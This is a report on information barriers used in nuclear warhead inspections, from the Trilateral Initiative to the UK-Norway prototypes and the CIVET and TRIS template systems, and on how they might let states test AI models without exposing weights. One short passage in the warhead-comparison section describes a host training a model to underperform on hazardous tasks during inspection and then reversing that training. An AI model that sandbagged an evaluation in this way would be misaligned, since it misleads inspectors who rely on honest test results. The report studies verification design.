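# Information barriers for AI model inspections: how a state could let its AI be tested without losing weights or secrets

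## What an information barrier is and why AI inspections would need one

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedure that processes secret data and releases only the kind of result both sides agreed on beforehand, usually "pass" or "fail". Weapons scientists developed it so that inspectors could check nuclear warheads without learning how to build one. A state that wanted to test a rival's AI models would face much the same problem, because the models are secret.

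The host is the state whose warhead or model is under inspection. The inspector is the other state, or an international body, that needs a truthful result. Both have reason to distrust the inspection equipment.

The host fears that the testing tool will carry information away. The worst loss would be the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Training data is also worth stealing, as are test scores that the host did not agree to share. Even the model's ordinary answers have value, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026); China called the accusation groundless.

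The inspector, by contrast, worries that the tool reveals too little. A "pass" alone is little evidence of a real test, because a device rigged to always show "pass" would give the same result. If the host built the tool, or was left alone with it overnight, the inspector needs some reason to believe that the result depends on the model.

### A test that both sides could want and neither would trust

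In an invented example, the host has a model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in 8 bits, for a total of 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. The inspector has 200 tasks that test for hazardous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack, and wants to know whether the model solves fewer than 40 of them. Researchers have proposed rules of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a treaty under which the training of a large model should stop once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark.

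Such a test requires an evaluation harness, which is software that gives the model its tasks, collects its answers and scores them. The three obvious arrangements for who runs the harness, and where, are all bad.

The host could run the tests itself and announce the result. This would protect its secrets, but the inspector would learn only what the host chose to announce. Alternatively, the host could hand over the weights. The inspector could then measure the model very well, but would also have a copy of it. A third option is for the host to keep the weights and let the inspector send tasks over a network connection, which is how outsiders use most commercial models. The inspector would then see every answer in full, including working solutions to hazardous tasks if the model can produce them, and the host would see all 200 tasks and could prepare for them next time. The inspector still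 could not tell whether it was testing the model the host declared or a weaker substitute.

An information barrier is an attempt at a fourth arrangement. The harness runs close to the weights, inside equipment that both sides have examined, and outputs only a yes or no to whether the model solved fewer than 40 tasks. That answer is one bit, compared with 8 trillion bits in the weights file. If the answer is yes, the inspector does not learn whether the model solved 39 tasks or none, and the host cannot choose which answer the inspector receives.

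For this to work, the equipment must pass two checks. In certification, the host verifies that the equipment cannot reveal the host's secrets. In authentication, the inspector verifies that the equipment is genuine and gives accurate results. Either check would be manageable alone, but the two conflict because what helps one side check the equipment tends to alarm the other.

An inspector who wants to authenticate a device would like to see the raw data, probe the circuits during a run, and take the device home afterwards to dismantle it. A host who wants to certify the device would rather hide the raw data, forbid probes, and keep anything that has been near the weights in the building. The host would prefer to use equipment it built itself, which the inspector has most reason to distrust. Whoever last had the device alone could have altered it, so neither side can rely on its own earlier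 examination once the other has had the device to itself. Much of the engineering in this field aims to let both parties check the same machine without either being able to tamper with it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The conflict over the equipment is one case of a general problem in arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes its account of this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists who set out to explain why arms control agreements are so rare. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying. But the same access can reveal weaknesses in the adversary that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The trade-off is harshest when a state cannot monitor from outside, for instance with satellites, and must enter facilities where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side.

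An inspection deal is possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspector is no more than the most that the host can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States was asking for seven. Daley notes that other disputes remained, so this gap was not the only obstacle. But the treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

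The size of the gap depends partly on the technology. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are big, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, so *a* is low. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. There *a* is high, because inspectors have to look closely to tell what the plant is making, and *b* is low, because looking that closely reveals so much else.

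Daley places computing for AI somewhere in between. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial plant that draws power and needs cooling, which helps a monitor, but its use for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes may complicate monitoring. His reference case is an agreement to declare training runs above a certain amount of computation, and he concedes that computation is an imperfect measure of what people worry about. Better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model from a run that stays under the limit, and a model that spends longer reasoning over each answer can gain abilities without a new training run.

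Those concessions are a good argument for testing the model directly. They also move the problem toward the fermenter end of the scale. A satellite can photograph a cooling plant, but nothing visible from outside the building shows whether a model can plan a cyberattack, so the testing has to happen where the weights are.

In the inequality, an information barrier is meant to raise *b*. A host that would never let an inspector read its model's answers might accept a device that reads them and outputs one bit. This requires a property Daley calls filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if the compliance claim can be separated, technically and institutionally, from everything else, and if the inspected party can verify what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by the inspectors to look away does not meet this standard. Daley regards it as conjecture whether monitoring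 of large AI clusters can meet it against a hostile state. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but does not think it settles the matter for a whole regime.

A barrier may also have drawbacks. If the inspector can't see the data, they must trust the device as well as the host, so *a* may go up along with *b*. A narrow output can also reveal more than it appears to, because an adversary can combine it with other information. Daley's examples are a series of routine reports that reveals the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and compliance data that becomes informative when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption. In the invented case, the inspector would learn little from one "pass", but if they saw a "pass" every month for a year and then a "fail" in March, they could tell roughly when the host's programme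 made its advance.

Daley mainly argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A host that fears such inferences shares less information, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. Meeting it takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more fearful. Better analytical tools don't break the cycle, because a tool that detects cheating from less data will also extract secrets from less data. Daley may be too pessimistic about a device that outputs only one bit, since most of his examples involve richer streams of information. But his account explains why a technically better monitor could leave two states further from agreement.

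It also explains why the number 40 cannot come from engineering. Somebody has to decide how much hazardous capability is tolerable and how sure the inspector must be. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley treats these decisions as political settlements that technical evidence constrains but does not determine.

### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

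In the autumn of 2026, the two leading AI powers were planning to talk about AI, but no inspection of this kind was under consideration. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel through which each government could notify the other of AI incidents. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) said neither measure had a mechanism for verification or enforcement. It described both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's capabilities.

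Progress after that was slow. The week the leaders next met, in Shenzhen in November, the incident channel was still not operational and contact ran mostly through senior officials, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

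Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This was the item closest to an inspection. The exchange would be useful groundwork, since two states that cannot agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on a device that tests it. But each could describe its methods in detail without giving the other access to a model. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

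Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that verification mechanisms were among the more suitable subjects for joint work between rivals. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, examine how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements need further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. The claim in the invented case, fewer than 40 out of 200, is concrete in the sense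 they describe.

Some Chinese commentary is more confident about the technology. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that a developer can already use cryptography to convince outsiders that an event took place, without exposing the model's weights or its data. The mathematics does allow this, but doing it for a trillion-parameter model on hardware that a hostile state controls is much harder.

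### Where the warhead comparison holds and where it breaks

AI inspections most resemble warhead inspections in the basic problem they pose. In both cases, an inspector needs one narrow fact about an object whose details the host will not show, and the measuring equipment has to come close to the object. The conflict between certification and authentication is also almost the same.

The nuclear record is also somewhat encouraging politically. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that states accepted inspectors and equipment near sensitive information. The strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, Washington and Moscow applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before long-range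 ones. Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, but this gives only limited support for information barriers. The systems in his survey tracked nuclear material, missiles and test explosions, using satellites, seismic sensors and fairly simple on-site measurements. Their success is evidence that rivals can accept inspections, but not that a device can examine secret information without revealing it.

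The most serious difference between the two kinds of inspection is that an AI model can be copied, while a warhead cannot be copied by measuring it. A careless measurement might reveal something about a warhead's design, but a rival with the design would still have to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Baker describes getting that material as the hardest step, with design and assembly relatively simple. Someone who steals a model's weights needs suitable computers to run them but nothing else from the host. In the invented case, the whole model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in a little over 13 minutes. The host would still have its original and might not notice the theft. A barrier around an AI test therefore has to guard against theft of the whole model, a danger that the designers of warhead equipment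 did not face in that form.

Copying is a problem for the inspector as well. An inspector can count and seal a warhead, but a model that passes the test may have a hundred copies on other machines, some with further training, that the test doesn't cover. If the host deletes a model that failed, the inspector has seen only one copy deleted. Daley makes the related point that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

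AI inspections also differ from warhead inspections in what they measure. Plutonium emits radiation regardless of what its owner wants, but a model's score depends on how the test questions are put to it and how it has been trained. A host that wants a "pass" could train the model to do badly on hazardous tasks, then undo the training after the inspectors leave. Even a perfect information barrier would transmit that misleading score unchanged. Protecting secrets and ensuring that the test is valid are separate problems, and warhead inspections offer more help with the first.

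The politics also differ. Daley limits the nuclear analogy to method, because some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity and shared vulnerability, while a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to let anyone measure that lead. The secrets also often belong to companies. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who finds that the US-China incident channel lacks private-sector involvement. An inspection would need that involvement, since a company whose weights sit next to the inspector's equipment will want to certify the equipment itself, regardless of what its government has signed.

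## How warhead inspections kept their measurements secret

An inspector can check a warhead for plutonium without opening its container, because some of the plutonium's radiation passes through the walls. The same radiation carries information about the warhead's design, so the measurement itself is secret.

### What the radiation gives away

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector counts the rays at each energy and produces a spectrum, whose peaks identify the isotopes. The relative sizes of the peaks show the proportions, such as how much of the plutonium is plutonium-239, which weapon designers want, and how much is plutonium-240, which they try to keep low. Neutron counts add an estimate of the mass. If the object is a bare hollow sphere of plutonium, a physicist can also use both measurements to estimate its radius and the thickness of its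 shell.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads, found that such measurements can give quantitative information about the nuclear material in a plutonium-based, single-stage warhead and about some of the surrounding materials. The measurements are less accurate for more complex designs, such as two-stage thermonuclear weapons.

A host would want to hide this data anyway, but the law also forbids sharing it with most possible inspectors. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek or receive such help. If Britain chose to show a Norwegian inspector the full spectrum of a British warhead, both countries could be in breach. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper the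 two governments submitted to a conference on the treaty, therefore rules out unrestricted access to warheads.

Nuclear-weapon states have more freedom to share information with each other. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a critical history of British research on disarmament, notes that the treaty does not substantially restrict exchanges between the United States and Britain, which share nuclear secrets under a 1958 agreement. No equivalent treaty covers AI models, so a host could choose to show an inspector more.

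In the 1960s, researchers in an American government exercise called Field Test 34 examined whether inspectors could tell that material from a dismantlement had really come from a nuclear weapon. As Plant recounts, they concluded that the host would almost certainly have to disclose something about the weapon's design before the inspectors could be confident. They also concluded that cheating, including tampering with the equipment, was a real risk. Engineers later developed information barriers to avoid the disclosure, but cheating is a risk with the barriers too.

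### From the detector to a coloured light

In a typical barrier, a detector stands next to the sealed container. Each gamma ray it absorbs produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. A processing unit measures the pulses and builds the spectrum in its memory. A program then finds the relevant peaks, calculates the property of interest and compares it with a threshold both sides agreed on beforehand. Depending on the result, the unit switches on a green or red light, which is all the inspectors see, and then erases the spectrum.

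An attribute check tests whether a stated property of an item is above or below an agreed threshold. The main alternative, a template check, compares the item with a reference item. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2002) describes the aim as showing that material is consistent with the host's declaration without revealing any of its classified characteristics. An information barrier alone cannot ensure this, because a badly chosen threshold can reveal a secret even if the inspector sees only a single coloured light.

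*Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, a set of project slides by Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009), lists four properties that a host might declare: the presence of nuclear material, its isotopic ratio, its mass and its age. According to the slides, the host would usually declare a lower bound rather than a precise number. In an invented example, a treaty sets the mass threshold at 500 grams and the warhead contains several kilograms. From a green light, the inspector learns only that the container holds more than 500 grams, which they would have assumed of any warhead. If the threshold were a few grams below the true mass, and the inspector knew that, a green light would reveal the mass to within a few grams.

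However, a wider margin between the threshold and the real value makes it easier to pass the test with something other than the warhead. In the example, a host could keep the warhead and put 600 grams of scrap plutonium in the container.

The threshold also has to stay fixed. An inspector who could change it between runs could combine individually harmless answers to find the mass by repeated halving. If the mass is known to lie between 0 and 10 kilograms, the inspector would first test whether it is above 5 kilograms, then whether it is above 2.5 or 7.5, depending on the first answer. Ten runs would narrow the mass down to about 10 grams, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

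Radioactive decay is random, so the light can also be wrong. A peak with *N* counts has a statistical uncertainty of about √*N*, which is 10% for 100 counts and 1% for 10,000. An item close to the threshold may produce green on one run and red on the next. Measuring for longer makes this less likely, as does setting the threshold well away from the values that both sides expect. Errors matter more behind a barrier than in an ordinary laboratory, because nobody can look at the spectrum afterwards to see whether an item that produced a red light only narrowly failed.

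The UK government, in an account of its research programme, noted that an information barrier's protection can come from hardware, from procedures that all the parties control, or from both. For example, the unit's casing is part of the barrier, and so is a rule that nobody may connect a cable to the unit.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative (1996 to 2002) was the first serious attempt to build such equipment for international inspectors. Its members were the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. Their aim, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), was to demonstrate practical ways for the agency to verify weapons material still in classified form. The agency employs people from many countries without nuclear weapons, so its inspectors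 could not see the raw measurements.

The three parties chose a short list of attributes: the container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be no more than 0.1, and the mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. Weapons-grade plutonium typically has a ratio of around 0.06, a figure that has long been public, so confirming that the material met the 0.1 limit identified its general type without revealing the exact, classified composition of any warhead.

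Much of the engineering came from parallel American work. In February 1999, a US working group met at Sandia National Laboratories to decide what a barrier for warhead measurements had to do and what its main parts should be (Fuller 2012, *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers*). The group then developed a design approach with Russian delegates to the Trilateral Initiative and to separate talks about a plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes the second application of this approach, a demonstration instrument.

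MacArthur (2001) specified a related American system that used two detectors to measure the attributes. It was intended for the threat-reduction programme that helped Russia secure its weapons material. A high-resolution gamma-ray spectrometer provided the isotopic information, and a neutron multiplicity counter recorded how often neutrons arrived in groups. A splitting nucleus releases several neutrons at once, so the rate of these groups helps to determine the mass. Both detectors had to sit behind the barrier because either could produce classified data. PNNL, a US government laboratory that reviewed the options for the Mayak store, also looked to a combination of neutron and gamma-ray counting.

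The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without bringing any weapons material under IAEA inspection. The parties considered the technical task complete, but neither government put the arrangements into practice. Both countries had changed presidents since the work began. Plant describes the George W. Bush administration as ambivalent, tending to hostile, toward any verification that did not rely solely on a country's own capabilities. He gives this as a reason Britain and the United States kept their joint research quiet, but the same attitude probably also made it harder to continue the initiative.

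### The barrier that Britain and Norway built

At a treaty conference in 2005, Britain offered to work on verification with other governments, and Norway accepted. The collaboration began in 2007 and brought together AWE, the British defence ministry and four Norwegian research bodies, with VERTIC, a non-governmental verification organisation, as an independent observer. It was the first attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and one without them to do such research together.

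According to Reistad and colleagues, the engineers assumed that each side would trust the barrier only if both had developed it. They also assumed that complex equipment would be hard to authenticate, and that even if specialists managed it, they would struggle to convince politicians. The design therefore had to be as simple as possible. The partners also left out the detector at first and concentrated on the electronics behind it.

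Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on a joint design and built two prototypes, one in each country. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit, light enough to carry around a site. Germanium detectors can separate gamma rays of very similar energies, which makes it harder to fool the equipment with a different material. The unit recorded the energies and checked whether they matched the declared substance. It showed green if the substance was present and red if it was absent or there was too little of it. The two countries reported that the unit gave no other information and deleted everything it had collected immediately after showing the result.

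The electronics were ordinary commercial components arranged in modules. At the inspectors' request, the host could swap out a module for them to take away and examine. Even after a measurement, the inspectors could check every module except the one that had processed the data. The partners' later work on trust in equipment addresses the harder question of how much such checks prove.

The first prototypes were built to detect cobalt-60 rather than plutonium. Cobalt-60 is a common radioactive source with two strong gamma-ray peaks, and it posed many of the same technical problems without involving any weapons information. Detecting it is much easier than measuring the composition of plutonium. Plant calls the early version "very simple" and thinks that in those years the project mattered more for who took part than for its technical content.

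After 2010 the partners developed a version for plutonium, which checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. In the autumn of 2012, they tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples weighing on the order of hundreds of grams, with a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The team then modified the barrier to make its calculations more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new method on internationally recognised standard samples.

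Norway and the United Kingdom tested the barrier on real plutonium, and by 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium "in a laboratory environment". They used the tests to assess how often it gave a false green or false red light, but their paper does not include the rates. They described the device as a research tool and said several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection. One was how to interpret the light when the item's true isotopic ratio is unknown, as it always would be in an inspection.

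When the project ended in 2016, the partners put the design documents, software and performance data on a public website, which let other researchers examine the method. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) analysed the published algorithm in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, and Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried it on used reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*.

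### Rehearsing an inspection in Norway

A barrier protects only the measurement. Inspectors in a weapons plant could also learn secrets from the tools, the containers or the layout of the rooms. The partners therefore rehearsed managed access, in which rules limit where inspectors go and what they see.

The planners invented two countries. Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had decided to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and had invited Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one of them. According to Hoibraten (2011), in *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration*, they began with a single warhead because they thought it the easiest task. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real positions. This reduced the legal risk, since Britain, the only one of the two with real warhead secrets, did the inspecting. It also let each team see the problem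 from the other side.

The British team visited the mock weapons plant in Norway in December 2008 to see the buildings and negotiate what they would be allowed to do. They returned in June 2009 for the inspection, which lasted several days. The mock bomb contained a cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium.

The inspectors first swept the dismantlement area with radiation monitors to make sure nothing was hidden there, and then had it sealed. While the inspectors watched, the host's staff used the information barrier to check the container that supposedly held the bomb. The Norwegians then took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight. After each stage, the barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core, and ordinary radiation detectors checked all the others. The inspectors could look at the ordinary detectors' readings directly, because a container with no radioactive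 material in it has no radiation signature to protect.

Norway and the United Kingdom described the host's precautions. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, walked through a metal detector and had escorts everywhere they went. The Norwegian hosts covered sensitive objects with shrouds. They supplied and operated all the equipment in the high-security area, and issued numbered notepads, which they collected and read before anyone left. The inspectors had an office outside this area where they could use their own computers.

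The seals were a rare case where the inspectors added something of their own. They mixed glitter into an adhesive and applied it to seals that the host had supplied. The random pattern was hard to copy, so they could detect a swapped seal by photographing the pattern, taking the image back to their office and comparing it with a later one. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

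The teams used the barrier four times, and it gave the expected result each time. The inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object from start to finish, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But four correct results with a strong cobalt source are weak evidence of the barrier's error rate. The teams also did not test whether they could detect tampering, and only pretended that both sides had certified and authenticated the equipment.

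The host also had lapses. It had too few people, and the inspectors at times outnumbered them, which gave some a chance to make measurements unsupervised. The host learned to be wary of requests that were harmless individually but whose answers could become sensitive in combination. The report suggests that a host might agree to such requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them together.

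The largest gap was that none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, and better staffing would not have fixed this. The barrier confirmed that the declared material was present, and the seals and cameras gave evidence that nobody had replaced the object during the inspection. But a host could have started with a fake that contained the right material. The partners called this the initialization problem and did not solve it. An AI inspection faces the same problem if the host presents a weaker model in place of the real one.

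### A less helpful host

The 2009 exercise was friendly, and the site in Norway did not have high security. So the partners held another exercise in December 2010 at an AWE site in Britain, with Britain as the host and Norway as the inspector. They used a low-security building but surrounded it with checkpoints like those a weapons plant might have. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, recounts that the planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to react to requests rather than offer help.

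The Norwegians expected a full briefing and plans of the building but got neither, and the hosts would not let them confirm the location by GPS. Only four inspectors could enter at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The hosts cited safety rules, but the limits also made the visitors easier to control. The inspectors had thought the word "facility" meant the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so the time the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing counted against their 75 minutes.

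The teams also tried a way to check equipment that the host supplies. The hosts brought out a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. The inspectors took one set apart in a laboratory. The hosts carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were meant to keep in view until the seals went on the container. Because the hosts did not know which seals the inspectors would take apart, tampering with any of them would have risked discovery. But both sides lost sight of the bag at times on the way, which made the check much less useful.

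The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in their findings. They could not rule out hidden routes for removing material. They also could not plan how to use an information barrier there, because the hosts refused to describe the container's construction and the inspectors did not know enough about the room to rule out a faked measurement. The visit shows that a working barrier may be useless to an inspector who knows too little about its surroundings. It does not show how a real host would behave, because the planners had set out to make the visit difficult.

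Plant reports that Norwegian participants saw the exercise as a turning point. They had only heard about Britain's security concerns before, and after experiencing them they accepted that the concerns were genuine.

### Measurements of real warheads

Norway and Britain reported no tests of their barrier on a real weapon. Most measurements of real warheads took place in a British-American programme that began in 2000 and remained unacknowledged for more than a decade. British scientists collected radiation data while AWE dismantled its retired Chevaline warheads, and Britain and the United States carried out joint measurement campaigns at the British plant where the warheads were dismantled. In 2011 the two countries rehearsed a dismantlement there with a realistic mock-up that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives.

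The Americans built another barrier for a joint exercise that year. It used a commercial neutron counter to estimate the mass of plutonium-240 and reported whether the plutonium mass passed a threshold. Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2017) write in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* that the two countries tested a modified version extensively in 2013 and 2014, and they call it a proof of principle. After the start command, the system automatically collected and analysed the data and displayed the result. This programme had access to more realistic objects than the one with Norway, but two nuclear allies that already share warhead secrets are a poor model for two rivals.

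Governments have been much more cautious in treaties. New START, the US-Russian arms treaty of 2010, allowed inspectors to use only fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear. Plant says such treaties have made limited use of verification technology because it is difficult to build equipment that both sides can trust.

### Was the research partly a performance?

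Some of this research may have served diplomacy more than disarmament. Plant makes this case in the most detail, and he was involved in the work himself. In 2016, he and a Norwegian colleague presented the barrier's measurement methods at an international meeting.

The timing of Britain's work with Norway looks suspicious because it began in 2007, the year the British parliament voted on whether to keep the country's nuclear weapons. The government won the vote that March, but more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's members of parliament voted against it. Research on verifying disarmament gave the party's leaders something to show these critics while they renewed the weapons.

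The British verification programme's small budget also suggests limited ambition. Plant estimates that the whole programme received £2 million to £3 million a year. He puts this at less than 0.01% of spending on nuclear weapons, which seems to be a slip, since his own figure of £40 billion over ten years implies about 0.06%, but that is still a small share. He also observes that Britain was happy to discuss dismantling warheads, which was very unlikely to happen soon, but became less comfortable as the work approached a real commitment. For example, Britain had promised to publish a model inspection protocol, but after a large exercise with the United States, Norway and Sweden in 2017, it promised only "model verification strategies".

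Plant nevertheless rejects the purely cynical explanation. He thinks the ministers responsible would have liked to give up nuclear weapons but judged the risk too great, and that the research was a way to contribute something in the meantime. His history also contains evidence against the cynical view, although he does not use it in this way. The most substantial work was the programme with the United States, and the government kept quiet about it for years, when it would have had reason to publicise it if the research had been only for show.

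The criticism still matters for AI, because governments could fund inspection research for the same mixture of reasons. However, the plutonium tests at Dounreay are as informative as they would have been under a government that intended to disarm. Politics may instead have affected how much work was left undone, including the trials that would have shown whether the barrier worked outside a laboratory.

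### Design rules for other equipment

Several of the principles behind these barriers have nothing to do with radiation, and designers of other inspection equipment could adopt them.

The most important rule is simplicity. Every additional chip or line of code is another place where one side could hide something and another thing the other side has to check. The British-Norwegian unit was simple, performing one calculation on one kind of data, and it was still difficult to authenticate. Years later, *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification* (Padilla, Siefert and colleagues) still described a barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the crux of the problem. This rule will be the hardest to follow for AI. A computer that runs a model with a trillion parameters can't be simple, although the part that turns the final score into a "pass" or "fail"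 could be.

A barrier should also keep no data after it has given its result. The safest way is to leave out permanent storage, so that the data disappears when the power goes off, rather than rely on a program to delete it. But then nobody can review a disputed result. The two sides can only repeat the measurement, and they need to agree in advance on when they will do so.

The equipment should have a single output with as few possible values as the inspection allows. In the British-Norwegian design, a red light could mean the material was missing or there was too little of it, and the inspectors could not tell which. A display that distinguished the two would have helped them investigate, but it would also have revealed more about the contents.

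Finally, if something goes wrong, the barrier should erase its data and shut down without giving any result. It should not show the detailed error message that engineers normally want for finding a fault, because that message can depend on the secret data, and someone who tampered with the equipment could use it to send that data out. But shutting down without a result gives a host that expects a red light a reason to make the equipment fail. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many failed runs the inspector will accept before treating them as a refusal.

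## Checking an item against a reference copy without seeing either

The British-Norwegian barrier could confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but any large enough lump of it would have passed. A template check is harder to fool because it compares an item's radiation with that of a real warhead. The two sides first choose an item they both accept as a genuine warhead of a particular type. Equipment behind an information barrier measures it, and they keep the result, called the template, under joint seal. When the host presents another warhead of that type, the equipment repeats the measurement, compares the result with the template and shows only whether they match.

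Two genuine warheads never give exactly the same reading, because decay is random and the plutonium in one may be slightly older or purer. The two sides therefore have to agree on how much difference to tolerate. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell 2014), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, advises choosing this tolerance carefully. Fakes get through if it is too loose, and real warheads fail if it is too tight.

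### Two American systems

In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) began with a deliberately unrealistic arrangement in which an impartial inspector would examine a missile without restriction, report one bit to colleagues and then lose all memory of the visit. Sastre, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed replacing this inspector with an automatic measuring system. Every measurement would take the same time, so that nobody could infer anything from an early finish, and the computer would have no memory that survived a loss of power.

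A template has to last from one inspection to the next, so the prototype that Brookhaven built in the early 1990s needed some permanent storage. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how the designers split this storage between the two sides. The host controlled a memory card that held the template in scrambled form. The inspecting side supplied a security card with the data needed to unscramble it, so the machine could read the template only with both cards in place. The security card also held check codes for the program, and the machine stopped if the program did not match them.

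Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) protected the template differently. Its detector had low resolution, and the software reduced each spectrum to the counts in 17 energy ranges. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a welded steel case that held two computers with a steel plate between them. One handled the secret data and the other ran the keypad and display. During a measurement, only numbered codes could pass between them, as flashes of light through pinholes in the plate, and the second computer displayed a fixed message for each code.

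TRIS saved the template on a small memory chip and signed it with a cryptographic key. It generated the key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side could work out the key alone and forge a template. The signature protected the template from alteration but did not hide its contents, so secrecy still depended on controlling access to the chip. TRIS declared a match only if the average squared difference between the two spectra was less than four times the amount expected from random error and normal variation between warheads.

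The tests were encouraging but limited. Sandia had used template matching since 1994 at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in sealed containers. Tewell summarises a later trial there, which compared CIVET with a forerunner of TRIS and a third system that measured neutrons as well as gamma rays. Different types of weapon were easy to tell apart, but individual weapons of the same type were very difficult to distinguish. A template check therefore could not stop a host from presenting the same warhead twice, so inspectors would still need tags or seals to count warheads. Tewell adds that only measurements on many matching and non-matching items would show how tight the tolerance could be.

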